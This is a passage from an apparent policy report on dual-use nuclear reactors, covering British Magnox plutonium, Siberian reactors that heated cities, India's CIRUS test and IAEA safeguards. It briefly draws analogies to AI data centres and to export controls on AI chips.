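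The option was cheap to install, but Palmer's engineering contacts estimated that running it would cost £12 million to £15 million a year for each station. Horobin would neither accept nor deny the figure. Palmer expected Hinkley Point to generate 500 megawatts at under a halfpenny per kilowatt-hour, or about £9 million for a year at full output. If Palmer's contacts were right, the military schedule would have more than doubled the cost of the electricity.

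The electricity board would not have borne any extra cost. It bought its fuel from the Atomic Energy Authority and sold it back after use, and Horobin said the Authority would adjust the price to compensate. A supply minister had already told the Commons (Hansard, 1958) that the Authority would also pay for the machinery and recover the money in the price of military plutonium. These arrangements gave the board no financial reason to resist, but they also made the true cost of nuclear electricity harder to work out. Palmer feared that foreign customers would stop trusting British figures. Horobin answered that Berkeley and Bradwell would still keep their fuel in for its full term, and that even Hinkley Point could do so with some of its fuel while using the rest to make plutonium.

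The plan shrank within a year. On 22 June 1959, Maudling told the Commons that the government would modify only Hinkley Point, because of recent developments "including the latest agreement with the United States" (Hansard, 1959). The two countries had amended their defence agreement that May (Hansard, 1959). When Palmer asked a week later what the abandoned work had cost, Horobin could not yet say. He defended the change of policy by saying "We do not stay put for ever" (Hansard, 1959).

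In April 1964, the year before Hinkley Point started up, the Prime Minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told Parliament that Britain was gradually ending military plutonium production and had no plans to use plutonium from civil reactors in its weapons (Hansard, 1964). The World Nuclear Association dates the end of military production at these reactors to 1964, but Britain did not announce until 1995 that it had stopped making fissile material for explosives.

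### The barter with the United States

Britain also obtained bomb material by trading plutonium from its reactors. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement, and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium for its weapons programme. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, which the Ministry of Defence compiled in 2000, divides the plutonium into three batches.

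| Batch | Plutonium | Source | American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A, 1960–69 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Partly military before 1964 |
| Barter B, 1964–69 | 4.1 tonnes | Included plutonium from civil stations | Civil, according to American assurances |
| Barter C, 1975–79 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Partly in nuclear weapons |

The civil plutonium went to uses such as making californium, a radioactive element that doctors used. Each gram of californium took about 100 kilograms of plutonium. But Britain received weapons material in exchange, and an energy minister, John Moore, conceded that the exports had "benefited the United Kingdom defence programme" (Hansard, 1983). Douglas-Home's 1964 promise could therefore hold for every gram of civil plutonium while the civil stations still helped to arm Britain, because the promise covered only where the plutonium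 ended up, not what Britain got in exchange for it.

The government's full report and the shorter one published with it are not entirely consistent about how the United States used British plutonium. The shorter report, the Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, cites American assurances that no British plutonium sent since 1964 was used in weapons. The full report limits this assurance to civil plutonium and says some Barter C plutonium was used in weapons. The full report is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and the government concedes more in it.

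### What the records can and cannot show

Magnox fuel cannot be stored indefinitely, because its cans are chemically reactive. Every British Magnox station therefore sent its fuel for reprocessing at the same plant at Windscale, which the government renamed Sellafield in 1981. At first the plant handled military and civil fuel in separate campaigns, since plutonium from high-burnup fuel would have spoiled the weapon-grade material. But it processed fuel from different stations together. The first fuel from Wylfa, the last Magnox station, contained relatively little plutonium-240, but Moore said in 1983 that most of its plutonium no longer had "a separate existence".

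Sellafield's operator accounts for plutonium much as a bank accounts for money, crediting each customer according to how much fuel it sent that year without trying to track particular atoms. This method is adequate for settling bills, but it cannot be used to determine whether plutonium from a given civil reactor ended up in a given shipment.

The Ministry of Defence discovered these limits when it reviewed the records of Aldermaston, the factory that makes the plutonium parts of British warheads. The records showed that 16.83 tonnes had arrived by March 1999 and 13.61 tonnes had left, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The actual stock was 3.51 tonnes, about 0.3 tonnes more. The ministry blamed poor record-keeping in the 1950s and early 1960s and considered the discrepancy reasonable, at 1.7 per cent of the plutonium received. No plutonium was missing, but the surplus equals the plutonium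 in nearly fifty bombs like those of 1945, and records that can understate a stock by that much might also overstate it.

The same review could not rule out that British civil plutonium was used in American weapons before the 1964 promise. The ministry called this possible in theory but very unlikely because, by its account, the first civil reactors started up only in August 1961, and their fuel still had to be irradiated, cooled and reprocessed before the plutonium could be shipped. It also admitted that there are no records that could settle the question "with absolute certainty".

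The ministry pointed out that Aldermaston had sent about 2.4 tonnes more plutonium to civil research sites than it had received from them, and took this as a sign that no one had diverted civil plutonium to British bombs. This is limited evidence, because the net tonnage reveals little about the grade of the plutonium sent each way, and the review did not follow fuel from the reactors through reprocessing. Deliveries to Aldermaston are also a poor measure of weapons production. They peaked at almost two tonnes in the year to March 1969, when the government said it was winding that production down, because they included plutonium for the barter that passed through the factory on its way to America.

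The overlap between the programmes arose largely from convenience. One organisation ran them both, and the ministry says that mixing them "was not seen as significant at the time". Secrecy then made the overlap worse. The military had no use for the lower-grade plutonium that Calder Hall and Chapelcross made when they were run to generate electricity, but the government kept it away from international inspectors for decades because anyone who knew how much there was could have estimated how much weapon-grade plutonium the same reactors had produced.

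### The 1962 test

The 1962 American test that used plutonium below weapon grade took place in Nevada. *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, a 1994 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy, calls the plutonium reactor-grade and gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons. The department named Britain as the source but withheld the mix of isotopes (U.S. Department of Energy). It also did not say which definition of reactor-grade it was using. In 1962 American officials used the term for any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Since the 1970s they have reserved it for 19 per cent or more and called the range in between fuel-grade.

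People who believe the plutonium was fuel-grade often add that no country has ever exploded a device made with true reactor-grade plutonium. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited an unnamed source who put the plutonium-240 content at 12 per cent. Australian safeguards officials suggested 14 to 18 per cent, and Jones argues for 20 to 23 per cent.

Jones begins in October 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford for 11 kilograms of plutonium with 20 per cent plutonium-240. Making this from natural uranium would have required about three times the burnup Hanford had ever reached, so the operators tried depleted uranium in C Reactor. The fuel kept rupturing, and they gave up in September 1959 with about 10 kilograms at 15 per cent. The Americans therefore had no reason to ask Britain for anything lower. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical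 division at Los Alamos, also told a newspaper in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available.

Britain had no obvious source of such plutonium, because its weapons reactors normally ran at low burnup and its civil stations were only just starting. Jones traces it to fuel for the civil stations, which the Atomic Energy Authority was testing in selected channels at Calder Hall and Chapelcross. By the second half of 1962, the fuel in the middle of these channels had reached a burnup of about 4,500. Reprocessing the middle two of the six rods in each channel would have given plutonium with 23 per cent plutonium-240, and reprocessing the middle four would have given about 20 per cent.

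Jones is probably right, although the argument is circumstantial. It depends on Mark's remark and on the test having taken place late enough in the year for this fuel to be ready, and the United States has never said which of 36 possible explosions it was. But the lower estimates rely heavily on private communications, and 12 or 14 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent plutonium that the Americans already had.

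Jones's explanation also reconciles two British statements that seem to conflict, both made after the American disclosure. Lord Henley, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the plutonium came from military reactors outside international safeguards, according to Hansard (1994). British Nuclear Fuels, which had taken over the reactors, confirmed that the plutonium was "civilian grade", according to Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests*. Both statements can be true if a military reactor was running civil fuel on a civil schedule. In that case, an inspector could not have worked out the plutonium's eventual use from knowing who owned the reactor or what the fuel was intended for.

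### The design reaches North Korea

In the 1980s North Korea built a reactor at Yongbyon with a graphite core, natural uranium fuel in Magnox cans, and carbon dioxide cooling. North Korean officials confirmed that they had modelled it on Calder Hall, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*. The British government told Parliament that technical information about Calder Hall had been public for more than 25 years (Hansard, 1992). It later said it did not know whether North Korea had used British plans (Hansard).

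The Yongbyon reactor is an inexact copy of those at Calder Hall. It produces 25 megawatts of heat from 50 tonnes of uranium, about a seventh of the output of a Calder Hall reactor. Ko and Shin, who work at South Korea's nuclear control institute, note that its gas ducts run in parallel, like those of Japan's Tokai-1 power station, an improved Magnox design. Calder Hall's ducts form an X. North Korea said at first that the reactor was for electricity, but American observers saw no power lines. Ko and Shin put its actual burnup at 200 to 300 megawatt-days per tonne, well within the range for producing weapons plutonium.

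The design suited North Korea for the same reasons it had suited Britain. It needs no enriched uranium or heavy water, the materials that suppliers controlled most carefully, so withholding them could not stop a country that had its own uranium and could make pure graphite. Other controls had more scope because North Korea still bought many goods abroad for the reactor and its fuel plants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2014). Britain also used its knowledge of the design to help inspectors, giving the International Atomic Energy Agency Magnox data to check the agency's computer program for reactor calculations (Hansard, 1994).

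## The Siberian weapons reactors that heated nearby cities

Three Soviet weapons reactors in Siberia supplied nearby cities with heat and electricity, whereas North Korea's claim that its reactor was for electricity was hard to believe. Almost 300,000 people relied on the Siberian reactors, so they kept running, and making weapon-grade plutonium, for about 16 years after Russia stopped putting it into bombs. Russia closed two of them in 2008 and the last in 2010, after the United States had paid most of the cost of replacing them with coal-fired plants.

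### How the cities came to depend on the reactors

Soviet engineers, like the Americans, wasted the heat from their first production reactors. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) identifies EI-2 as the first Soviet dual-purpose reactor. It started up in 1958 at Seversk, a closed city near Tomsk. It mainly produced plutonium, but it also supplied 100 megawatts of electricity and 200 megawatts of heat for housing. Its cooling water circulated in a closed loop, as N Reactor's later did, and passed through heat exchangers to make steam. The added complexity caused the operators trouble in the early years.

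Three larger reactors followed in the mid-1960s and outlasted all the others. ADE-4 and ADE-5 were at Seversk, and ADE-2 was at Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk, in a cavern that prisoners and then soldiers had dug about 250 metres under a mountain. Each reactor held about 300 tonnes of natural uranium in a graphite block with some 2,800 vertical channels, and at full power made 65 kilograms of plutonium in 42 days. The designers had meant ADE-1, an earlier reactor at Zheleznogorsk, to generate electricity as well. It never did, because the heat and power plant it needed was unfinished, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

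The Soviet government built Seversk and Zheleznogorsk for the weapons programme and heated them by piping hot water from the reactors to people's homes. Winter temperatures there can fall to −40°C. City officials described their dependence on the reactors to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, for its report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004). The two Seversk reactors supplied about 70 per cent of that city's heat and electricity, and the plant had sold its surplus to Tomsk since 1973. The ADE-2 reactor supplied 60 per cent of Zheleznogorsk's heat and 98 per cent of its electricity.

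### The by-product becomes the product

By 1992 Russia had closed ten of its 13 production reactors, and President Boris Yeltsin had promised to close the other three by 2000. Until 1993 these three ran to make plutonium, with heat and electricity as by-products. After that they ran to supply heat and electricity but still produced plutonium, according to NNSA's *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008).

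The reactors and their fuel stayed the same. Operators still removed the fuel at a burnup of 650 to 800 megawatt-days per tonne (Diakov, 1994, *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia*). That is close to the burnup on Calder Hall's military schedule and far below that on any civil schedule.

Calder Hall's operators could leave fuel in the reactor for longer when they wanted only electricity, but the Siberian operators could not. Their fuel was uranium metal in thin aluminium, designed to last a few months in the reactor and then dissolve easily in acid. Von Hippel and Bunn explain in *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors* that it could not be stored for long either. After about a year under water, the aluminium developed pinholes and the uranium began to corrode, and the corroded fuel can catch fire in air. Each reactor discharged at least 1,000 tonnes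 of fuel a year.

The Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) therefore kept reprocessing the fuel, separating up to 1.2 tonnes of unneeded weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 6 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for a Nagasaki-type weapon every two days. Russia changed only what happened after reprocessing, storing the plutonium instead of putting it into warheads, so an inspector who saw only the reactors could not have detected the change.

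### The search for another source of heat

The American effort to close the reactors began with an optimistic estimate. In autumn 1993 Evgeny Velikhov, director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, suggested replacing them with gas turbines based on bomber engines. He took the idea to Frank von Hippel, a physicist then working at the White House. The manufacturer needed about $25 million to retool, and Velikhov expected the gas company Gazprom to pay for installing the turbines.

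On 23 June 1994 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors*. It required the three reactors to close by 2000 and barred using their new plutonium in weapons. It also prohibited the two countries from restarting the reactors they had already closed, including Hanford's N Reactor. Replacement heat and power "should be developed on the same schedule", but the agreement left open who would pay. Gazprom wanted American money for the turbines and pipelines, and the agreement never entered into force.

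The governments considered four replacements in all. The estimates below come from von Hippel and Bunn, GAO and the NNSA.

| Plan | First estimate | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines at Seversk, later with a coal plant at Zheleznogorsk | $25 million, for retooling only | Almost $700 million, then up to $1 billion | No one would pay |
| New nuclear plants | $1.4 billion | | Too expensive |
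| New cores for the existing reactors | About $160 million, half of it American | $335 million, all of it American | Minatom withdrew in 2000 |
| Coal plants at both cities | $466 million | About $1 billion | Completed by 2010 |

Converting the cores meant keeping the reactors but changing their fuel. The new fuel, made of enriched uranium dioxide particles in solid aluminium, would last well enough in storage that it wouldn't need reprocessing. Erbium in the core would absorb many of the neutrons that had been turning uranium-238 into plutonium. A second Gore-Chernomyrdin agreement, in September 1997, replaced the plan to close the reactors with a plan to convert them by 2000, and took effect immediately. The White House said the converted reactors would make only a "tiny fraction" as much plutonium as before, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997).

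The engineers planned to use weapon-grade uranium in the new fuel, partly because each reactor already had some in about 100 of its channels. Von Hippel and his co-author Matthew Bunn thought this would be worse than the plutonium, because weapon-grade uranium is easier to make into a bomb and workers would have had to move hundreds of thousands of pocket-sized pieces of it hundreds of miles every year. The project team replied that low-enriched fuel would cost more and take longer. Von Hippel and Bunn had taken a side in this dispute, but specialists at Argonne National Laboratory agreed with them about the cost. By September 2000 the project had switched to low-enriched uranium.

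Repurposing the reactors also meant following new rules, as it would have at Hanford. A reactor that made only heat and electricity needed a licence from Russia's civilian nuclear regulator. Alexander Dmitriev, a senior official at the regulator who had once run the two Seversk reactors, feared that the new core would develop hot spots, and he would not accept the safety analysis.

Meanwhile the estimated cost had doubled, and after the 1998 financial crisis Russia said it could not pay its half. In February 2000 Minatom told the Americans that it no longer favoured conversion and proposed fossil-fuel plants instead (Kudrik, 2001). Von Hippel and Bunn argue persuasively that Minatom changed its mind because conversion might have spent more than $300 million of American money on reactors with only a few years left. Once the reactors stopped making weapon-grade plutonium, the United States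 would have had no reason to pay for anything else, and the cities would still have needed a new source of heat.

### What it took to close them

Under a March 2003 agreement, the United States would refurbish an old coal plant at Seversk and build a new one at Zheleznogorsk, and the reactors would run until the coal plants were ready. The US Energy Department estimated that the reactors could otherwise run for about 15 more years and make another 25 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia Agreement on Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdowns, March 12*. The plutonium estimate is probably too high, since GAO's figure of up to 1.2 tonnes a year gives at most 18 tonnes over 15 years.

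Safety concerns did not close the reactors any sooner. American and Russian experts ranked them among the most dangerous in the world, and in 1999 one at Seversk ejected fuel onto the top of its core. Even so, Russian regulators told GAO that they would renew the licences every year unless there was a "calamity".

The cities needed the heat in winter, but they did not need all three reactors all year. In 2003 American and Russian officials identified ways to cut plutonium output by up to a quarter before closure, including longer summer shutdowns, which staff at Zheleznogorsk said would be easy. Minatom refused, saying it preferred to concentrate on closing the reactors. A State Department official thought it really refused because it did not want Americans checking inside the reactors. The agreed coal plants would also supply less heat and electricity than the reactors did, but officials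 in both cities said this would be enough.

Jobs were another reason to keep the reactors open. Minatom's first deputy minister expected closure to eliminate 10,000 to 13,000 jobs across the two cities. Tomsk's city council had earlier approved a nuclear replacement, mainly to keep the reactor workers employed. American officials worried that Russia might keep running the old reactors after it no longer needed the heat, to protect those jobs.

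The United States offered to pay for both plants because it feared that Russian budget problems would delay them. GAO warned that this gave Russia little incentive to control costs. According to NNSA's *Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production*, by 2006 the estimate was $387 million for Seversk and $570.5 million for Zheleznogorsk, and Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were contributing. The United States committed $926 million, according to Bellona's *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (2008).

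The reactors closed as the coal plants replaced them. GAO noted that a new boiler and turbine started up at Seversk in December 2007, which let the two reactors there run alternately. ADE-4 closed on 20 April 2008 and ADE-5 on 5 June, each months ahead of schedule.

At Zheleznogorsk, operators stopped ADE-2 on 31 May 2009 but kept the option of restarting it in September if the coal plant was late (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Plutonium production reactor in Zheleznogorsk shut down*, 2009). It was running again by February 2010, when a fuel element failed and stopped it for two days. It closed permanently on 15 April 2010, a month after the last replacement turbine passed acceptance (World Nuclear News, *Ceremony marks end of a nuclear era*, 2010) and almost sixteen years after the first agreement.

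### The plutonium left over

The three reactors made 18 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium after 1994, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). This is enough for about 3,000 bombs of the 1945 type. Russia stored the plutonium as oxide, with 10 tonnes at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk. Diakov's 2011 estimate, based on the reactors' power and running time, is 15 tonnes. Russia had promised to turn 9 tonnes of the plutonium into reactor fuel.

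The 1997 agreement allowed American monitors to check the seals on the containers and measure some at random, to confirm that the plutonium inside was weapon-grade and recently made. The monitoring was hard to arrange because Russia treated the exact mix of isotopes in its weapon-grade plutonium as secret. According to von Hippel and Bunn, there was still no monitoring at the end of 2000, so for several years the United States had only Russia's word that the plutonium was not going into weapons. By 2004, Americans were verifying the quantities, according to GAO.

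### The connection with Chernobyl

The Soviet production reactors also influenced a civilian design, the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Von Hippel and Bunn trace its ancestry from Fermi's pile through Hanford to the Siberian reactors. The RBMK kept the graphite block and the separate water-cooled fuel channels, along with serious weaknesses. It had no robust containment building, and losing the cooling water could speed up the chain reaction. Unlike in the production reactors, water boiled inside the RBMK's channels, but the designs were similar enough that in March 2000 Minatom suggested running the Siberian reactors on RBMK fuel. The popular story of bomb reactors developing into power stations is therefore more accurate for the Soviet Union than for the United States, although Soviet engineers also built new reactors to a related design rather than converting the old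 ones.

After Chernobyl, the United States stopped N Reactor within months and never restarted it. The Siberian reactors, with some safety improvements, ran for more than twenty years longer, under the Soviet Union and then Russia. This was partly because the American government needed less plutonium by then, and partly because civilians relied on the reactors for different things. N Reactor supplied electricity to a regional grid that had other power stations, including dams on the Columbia. The reactors at Seversk supplied hot water to Tomsk, about 15 kilometres away, and a distant plant could not have replaced that heat.

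### When people depend on a data centre

People could depend on an AI data centre in the same way if it ran an essential service, such as a hospital's systems or the control of a power grid, and no other site could take over. Anyone who wanted to close it would first have to provide a substitute, and the owner could bargain over who paid for it.

Customers would usually depend less on a particular AI data center than the Siberian cities did on their reactors, because computing work can move. An operator with spare chips elsewhere can copy the weights and data there and serve the same customers over the network. This is harder if chips are scarce or the law requires the data to stay in the country. If only one company can supply the model, its customers depend more on that company than on any particular building.

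The Siberian reactors made heat and plutonium in the same fuel, so Russia could not have one without the other unless it replaced the fuel or the reactors. A data centre's operator, by contrast, can stop military work without stopping civilian work. Civilian dependence might therefore be a good reason to keep a data centre open, but not to let the military keep using it.

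## India's CIRUS reactor and the rules on peaceful use

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use these supplies only for peaceful purposes. CIRUS went from peaceful research to weapons, the opposite direction from the Siberian reactors that began as weapons plants and ended up heating cities, and its operators did not have to alter it. Much of today's system for controlling nuclear exports dates from the response to that test.

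### Reactors as foreign policy

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a new agency to manage an international pool of fissile material for peaceful use. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. Congress had changed the law in 1954 so that the United States could share civilian nuclear technology. Holl and colleagues write that Eisenhower saw American nuclear knowledge as one of the country's "wasting assets" because other countries would eventually acquire it themselves, and he thought the United States should use it to gain influence while it still had a lead. Within two years, the United States had signed 39 bilateral agreements.

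Britain and Canada were also looking for customers, and India was an attractive one. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, chaired the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955. He told the delegates that nuclear power would soon give many countries fissile material, and that making bombs from it would be a fairly small step.

Canada agreed in April 1956 to give India a copy of its NRX research reactor as development aid. According to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. The United States sold India 21 short tons (19 tonnes) of heavy water for the reactor at $28 a pound, or about $1.2 million in all, according to US Atomic Energy Commission minutes.

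CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat from natural uranium fuel, which India could make itself. At Hanford's rate of slightly under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, a reactor of that size running at full power all year would make about 13 kilograms, enough for two plutonium bombs like those of 1945.

### What India promised

The 1956 agreement with Canada limited the reactor to peaceful purposes but did not define "peaceful" or provide for inspections. The American contract, as the US State Department (1970) quoted it to its embassy in New Delhi, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", also without defining "peaceful". Some American documents date this contract to March 1956 and others to March 1960.

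Canada tried to add checks when it negotiated the supply of fuel. A Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed the resulting letter of February 1960 to an American official on condition that the official did not keep a copy, and the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, even though, according to the letter, no one could tell it apart from plutonium made in the Indian fuel beside it.

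The American replied that this meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson privately agreed that the terms were weak, but said Canada was too committed to the project to insist on better ones. If Canada refused the terms, India might finish the reactor alone and fill it with Indian fuel. Canadian officials feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. Both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet.

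Bhabha had also opposed international inspection on principle, because it would apply only to countries that needed help and not to those that already had the technology. His objection had some merit, but it also suited a government that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

India needed a reprocessing plant as well as the reactor. In 1959 it bought designs for one from Vitro International, an American firm whose parent company had worked on Hanford's. Indian engineers built the plant themselves, so no supplier had a right to inspect it. Few people at the time considered such a sale dangerous.

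Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS saw data in June 1968 suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). They could report their concern but had no power to stop the work. A country that sold AI chips abroad on a promise of civilian use would be in much the same position unless it could inspect how the buyer used them.

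### A "peaceful nuclear explosion"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises only the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. India could have joined only as a non-nuclear state, and it refused, arguing that the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons.

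India was therefore bound only by its promises to its suppliers. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not consider it peaceful to use CIRUS plutonium in an explosive, even for engineering. It reasoned that a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave India a similar warning after India stopped releasing figures on plutonium production.

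According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted in February 1972 that India would call any test peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements. But American agencies gave the subject low priority, and that August they put the chance that India had already decided to test at "roughly even". The historian George Perkovich believes work on the components began in spring 1972. If so, conversion took about two years from then, with the plutonium already available.

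On the day of the test, India's foreign secretary telephoned Schneider, the American embassy's deputy head, to announce a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to The Statesman, India maintained that it had broken no agreement. Indian newspapers also pointed to a new treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that treated peaceful explosions separately from weapons tests. American diplomats answered that the provision concerned two countries that already had nuclear weapons. They argued in the US State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* that a country without nuclear weapons could not develop a peaceful explosive without also becoming able to make a bomb.

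India had an arguable case on the wording alone, and it had been fairly open about its interest in peaceful nuclear explosions. Schneider (1974) reviewed India's earlier statements in a cable on the day of the test, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, and found "no dissimulation". But India knew how the Americans understood the heavy-water contract and went ahead without settling the disagreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India has since acknowledged that it was testing a weapon design, which makes its claim of a peaceful purpose hard to accept.

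In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that most nuclear crises have been disputes of this kind, about where governments should draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She rejects the idea that nuclear technology has a clear line between the two while AI has none.

### The missing heavy water

The United States was slow to enforce India's promise of peaceful use, partly because doing so meant admitting its own role. Officials told congressional staff that the test had nothing to do with the United States. The State Department later said that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so no one could prove whose had helped make the plutonium.

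*Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin, 1987) shows why this was a poor excuse. The State Department admitted that CIRUS had started up with only American heavy water, and a reactor of this kind loses about 0.3 per cent of its heavy water a year. By 1974, replacements would have made up about 4 per cent of the total, unless India had deliberately removed the American water.

Anderson reports in *Slow Release* that American officials searched Washington for the records of the heavy water and eventually found them in a cupboard at the New Delhi embassy. In the meantime, Canada took most of the blame. Britain also muted its criticism. It had just carried out its own nuclear test in Nevada, and it wanted India's permission to fly Concorde over the country.

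Some American officials wanted a firmer response. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) warned that ignoring the misuse of CIRUS would encourage other countries to do the same. But even this paper advised waiting until after talks about Tarapur, a nuclear power station the United States had built in India. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation, and the Soviet Union took over some of the supply.

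### New conditions on exports

After the test, the main suppliers began meeting in secret and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, closed several of the gaps India had used. A buyer must explicitly rule out using the goods to make any nuclear explosive, and inspections must continue for as long as the buyer has the goods. Suppliers should be especially cautious about selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. If a buyer breaks the rules, suppliers should consult one another and avoid undermining each other's response.

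The American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further, allowing a country without recognised nuclear weapons to buy American reactor fuel only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear plants, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Before allowing a country to reprocess American-supplied fuel, the American government also had to consider whether it would learn of any diversion early enough to respond. Leventhal (2005), who investigated the matter as a Senate staff member, argues in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the law would not exist without CIRUS and the discovery that the reactor had used American heavy water.

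Tarapur became a test of the new law. Its reactors used enriched uranium fuel, which India could not then make itself, so the United States had more leverage than it did over CIRUS. When the law cut off American fuel after 1980, India said it would consider itself free of its obligations. Milhollin thinks India was bluffing. Rather than find out, the United States arranged for France to supply the fuel under the existing safeguards, so India kept its fuel supply without accepting inspection of all its plants.

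The controls still hindered India, which left a finished power reactor at Madras idle for two years in the early 1980s rather than import heavy water that came with conditions. When the reactor started in 1983, India did not make enough heavy water to fill it. Milhollin concluded that India had either secretly bought about 100 tonnes from China or taken it from plants under inspection. By then India was also building Dhruva, a larger version of CIRUS that no foreign supplier had a right to inspect. According to Arms Control Wonk (2005), CIRUS was India's main source of weapons plutonium until Dhruva took over that role. CIRUS kept running until 2010.

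In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, deciding for itself which were which, and would open only the civilian ones to inspectors. The physicist M. V. Ramana objected in *Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a collection of conference papers (Huntley and Sasikumar 2006), that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. The imports could then help India's weapons programme even if inspectors confirmed that India had used every imported tonne peacefully. Other contributors thought that a country as important as India would do more for non-proliferation inside the system than outside it.

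### How safeguards work

Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, the agency checks only the plants and materials covered by safeguards agreements. It concluded that these remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This conclusion does not cover India's other plants.

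The process has five main steps:

1. The government declares each plant's design, including its layout, the material it will hold and how that material will move. It should do this as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the actual plant.
2. The operator divides the plant into areas and records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in each one. At intervals it measures the stock and works out whether the figures balance.
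3. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras where material might be removed. A broken seal or a gap in the recording tells them where to look more closely.
4. Inspectors visit the plant to check the records, count items, measure some of them and take samples for laboratory analysis.
5. IAEA staff compare all this with the government's reports and other information about the country, and try to resolve any discrepancies.

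A government trying to cheat might replace fuel with dummies, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or exaggerate its losses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists all of these methods and gives the figures below. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that a country could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

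| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA calls the last column "conversion time" and assumes that the country already has working factories and the other parts of the bomb. These times determine how quickly inspectors need to detect missing material. Inspectors must therefore check separated plutonium much more often than used fuel, which a country would still have to reprocess.

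A bomb can contain less plutonium than the 8-kilogram figure, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to a proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. The present values are therefore partly a compromise between technical caution and cost.

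### Why a large plant is harder to check

The operator balances the plant's books with a simple sum:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a small reprocessing plant starts the year with 4 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 in used fuel, ships 98 and ends with 5.3. It should have 6 kilograms left, so 0.7 are unaccounted for. If measurements of the plutonium passing through the plant are accurate to about 1 per cent, the error is about 1 kilogram, so the gap is probably measurement error, though a missing 8 kilograms would be obvious.

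With the same accuracy, a larger plant could lose a bomb's worth of plutonium within the error:

| Plutonium handled in a year | Error at 1 per cent | Error in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
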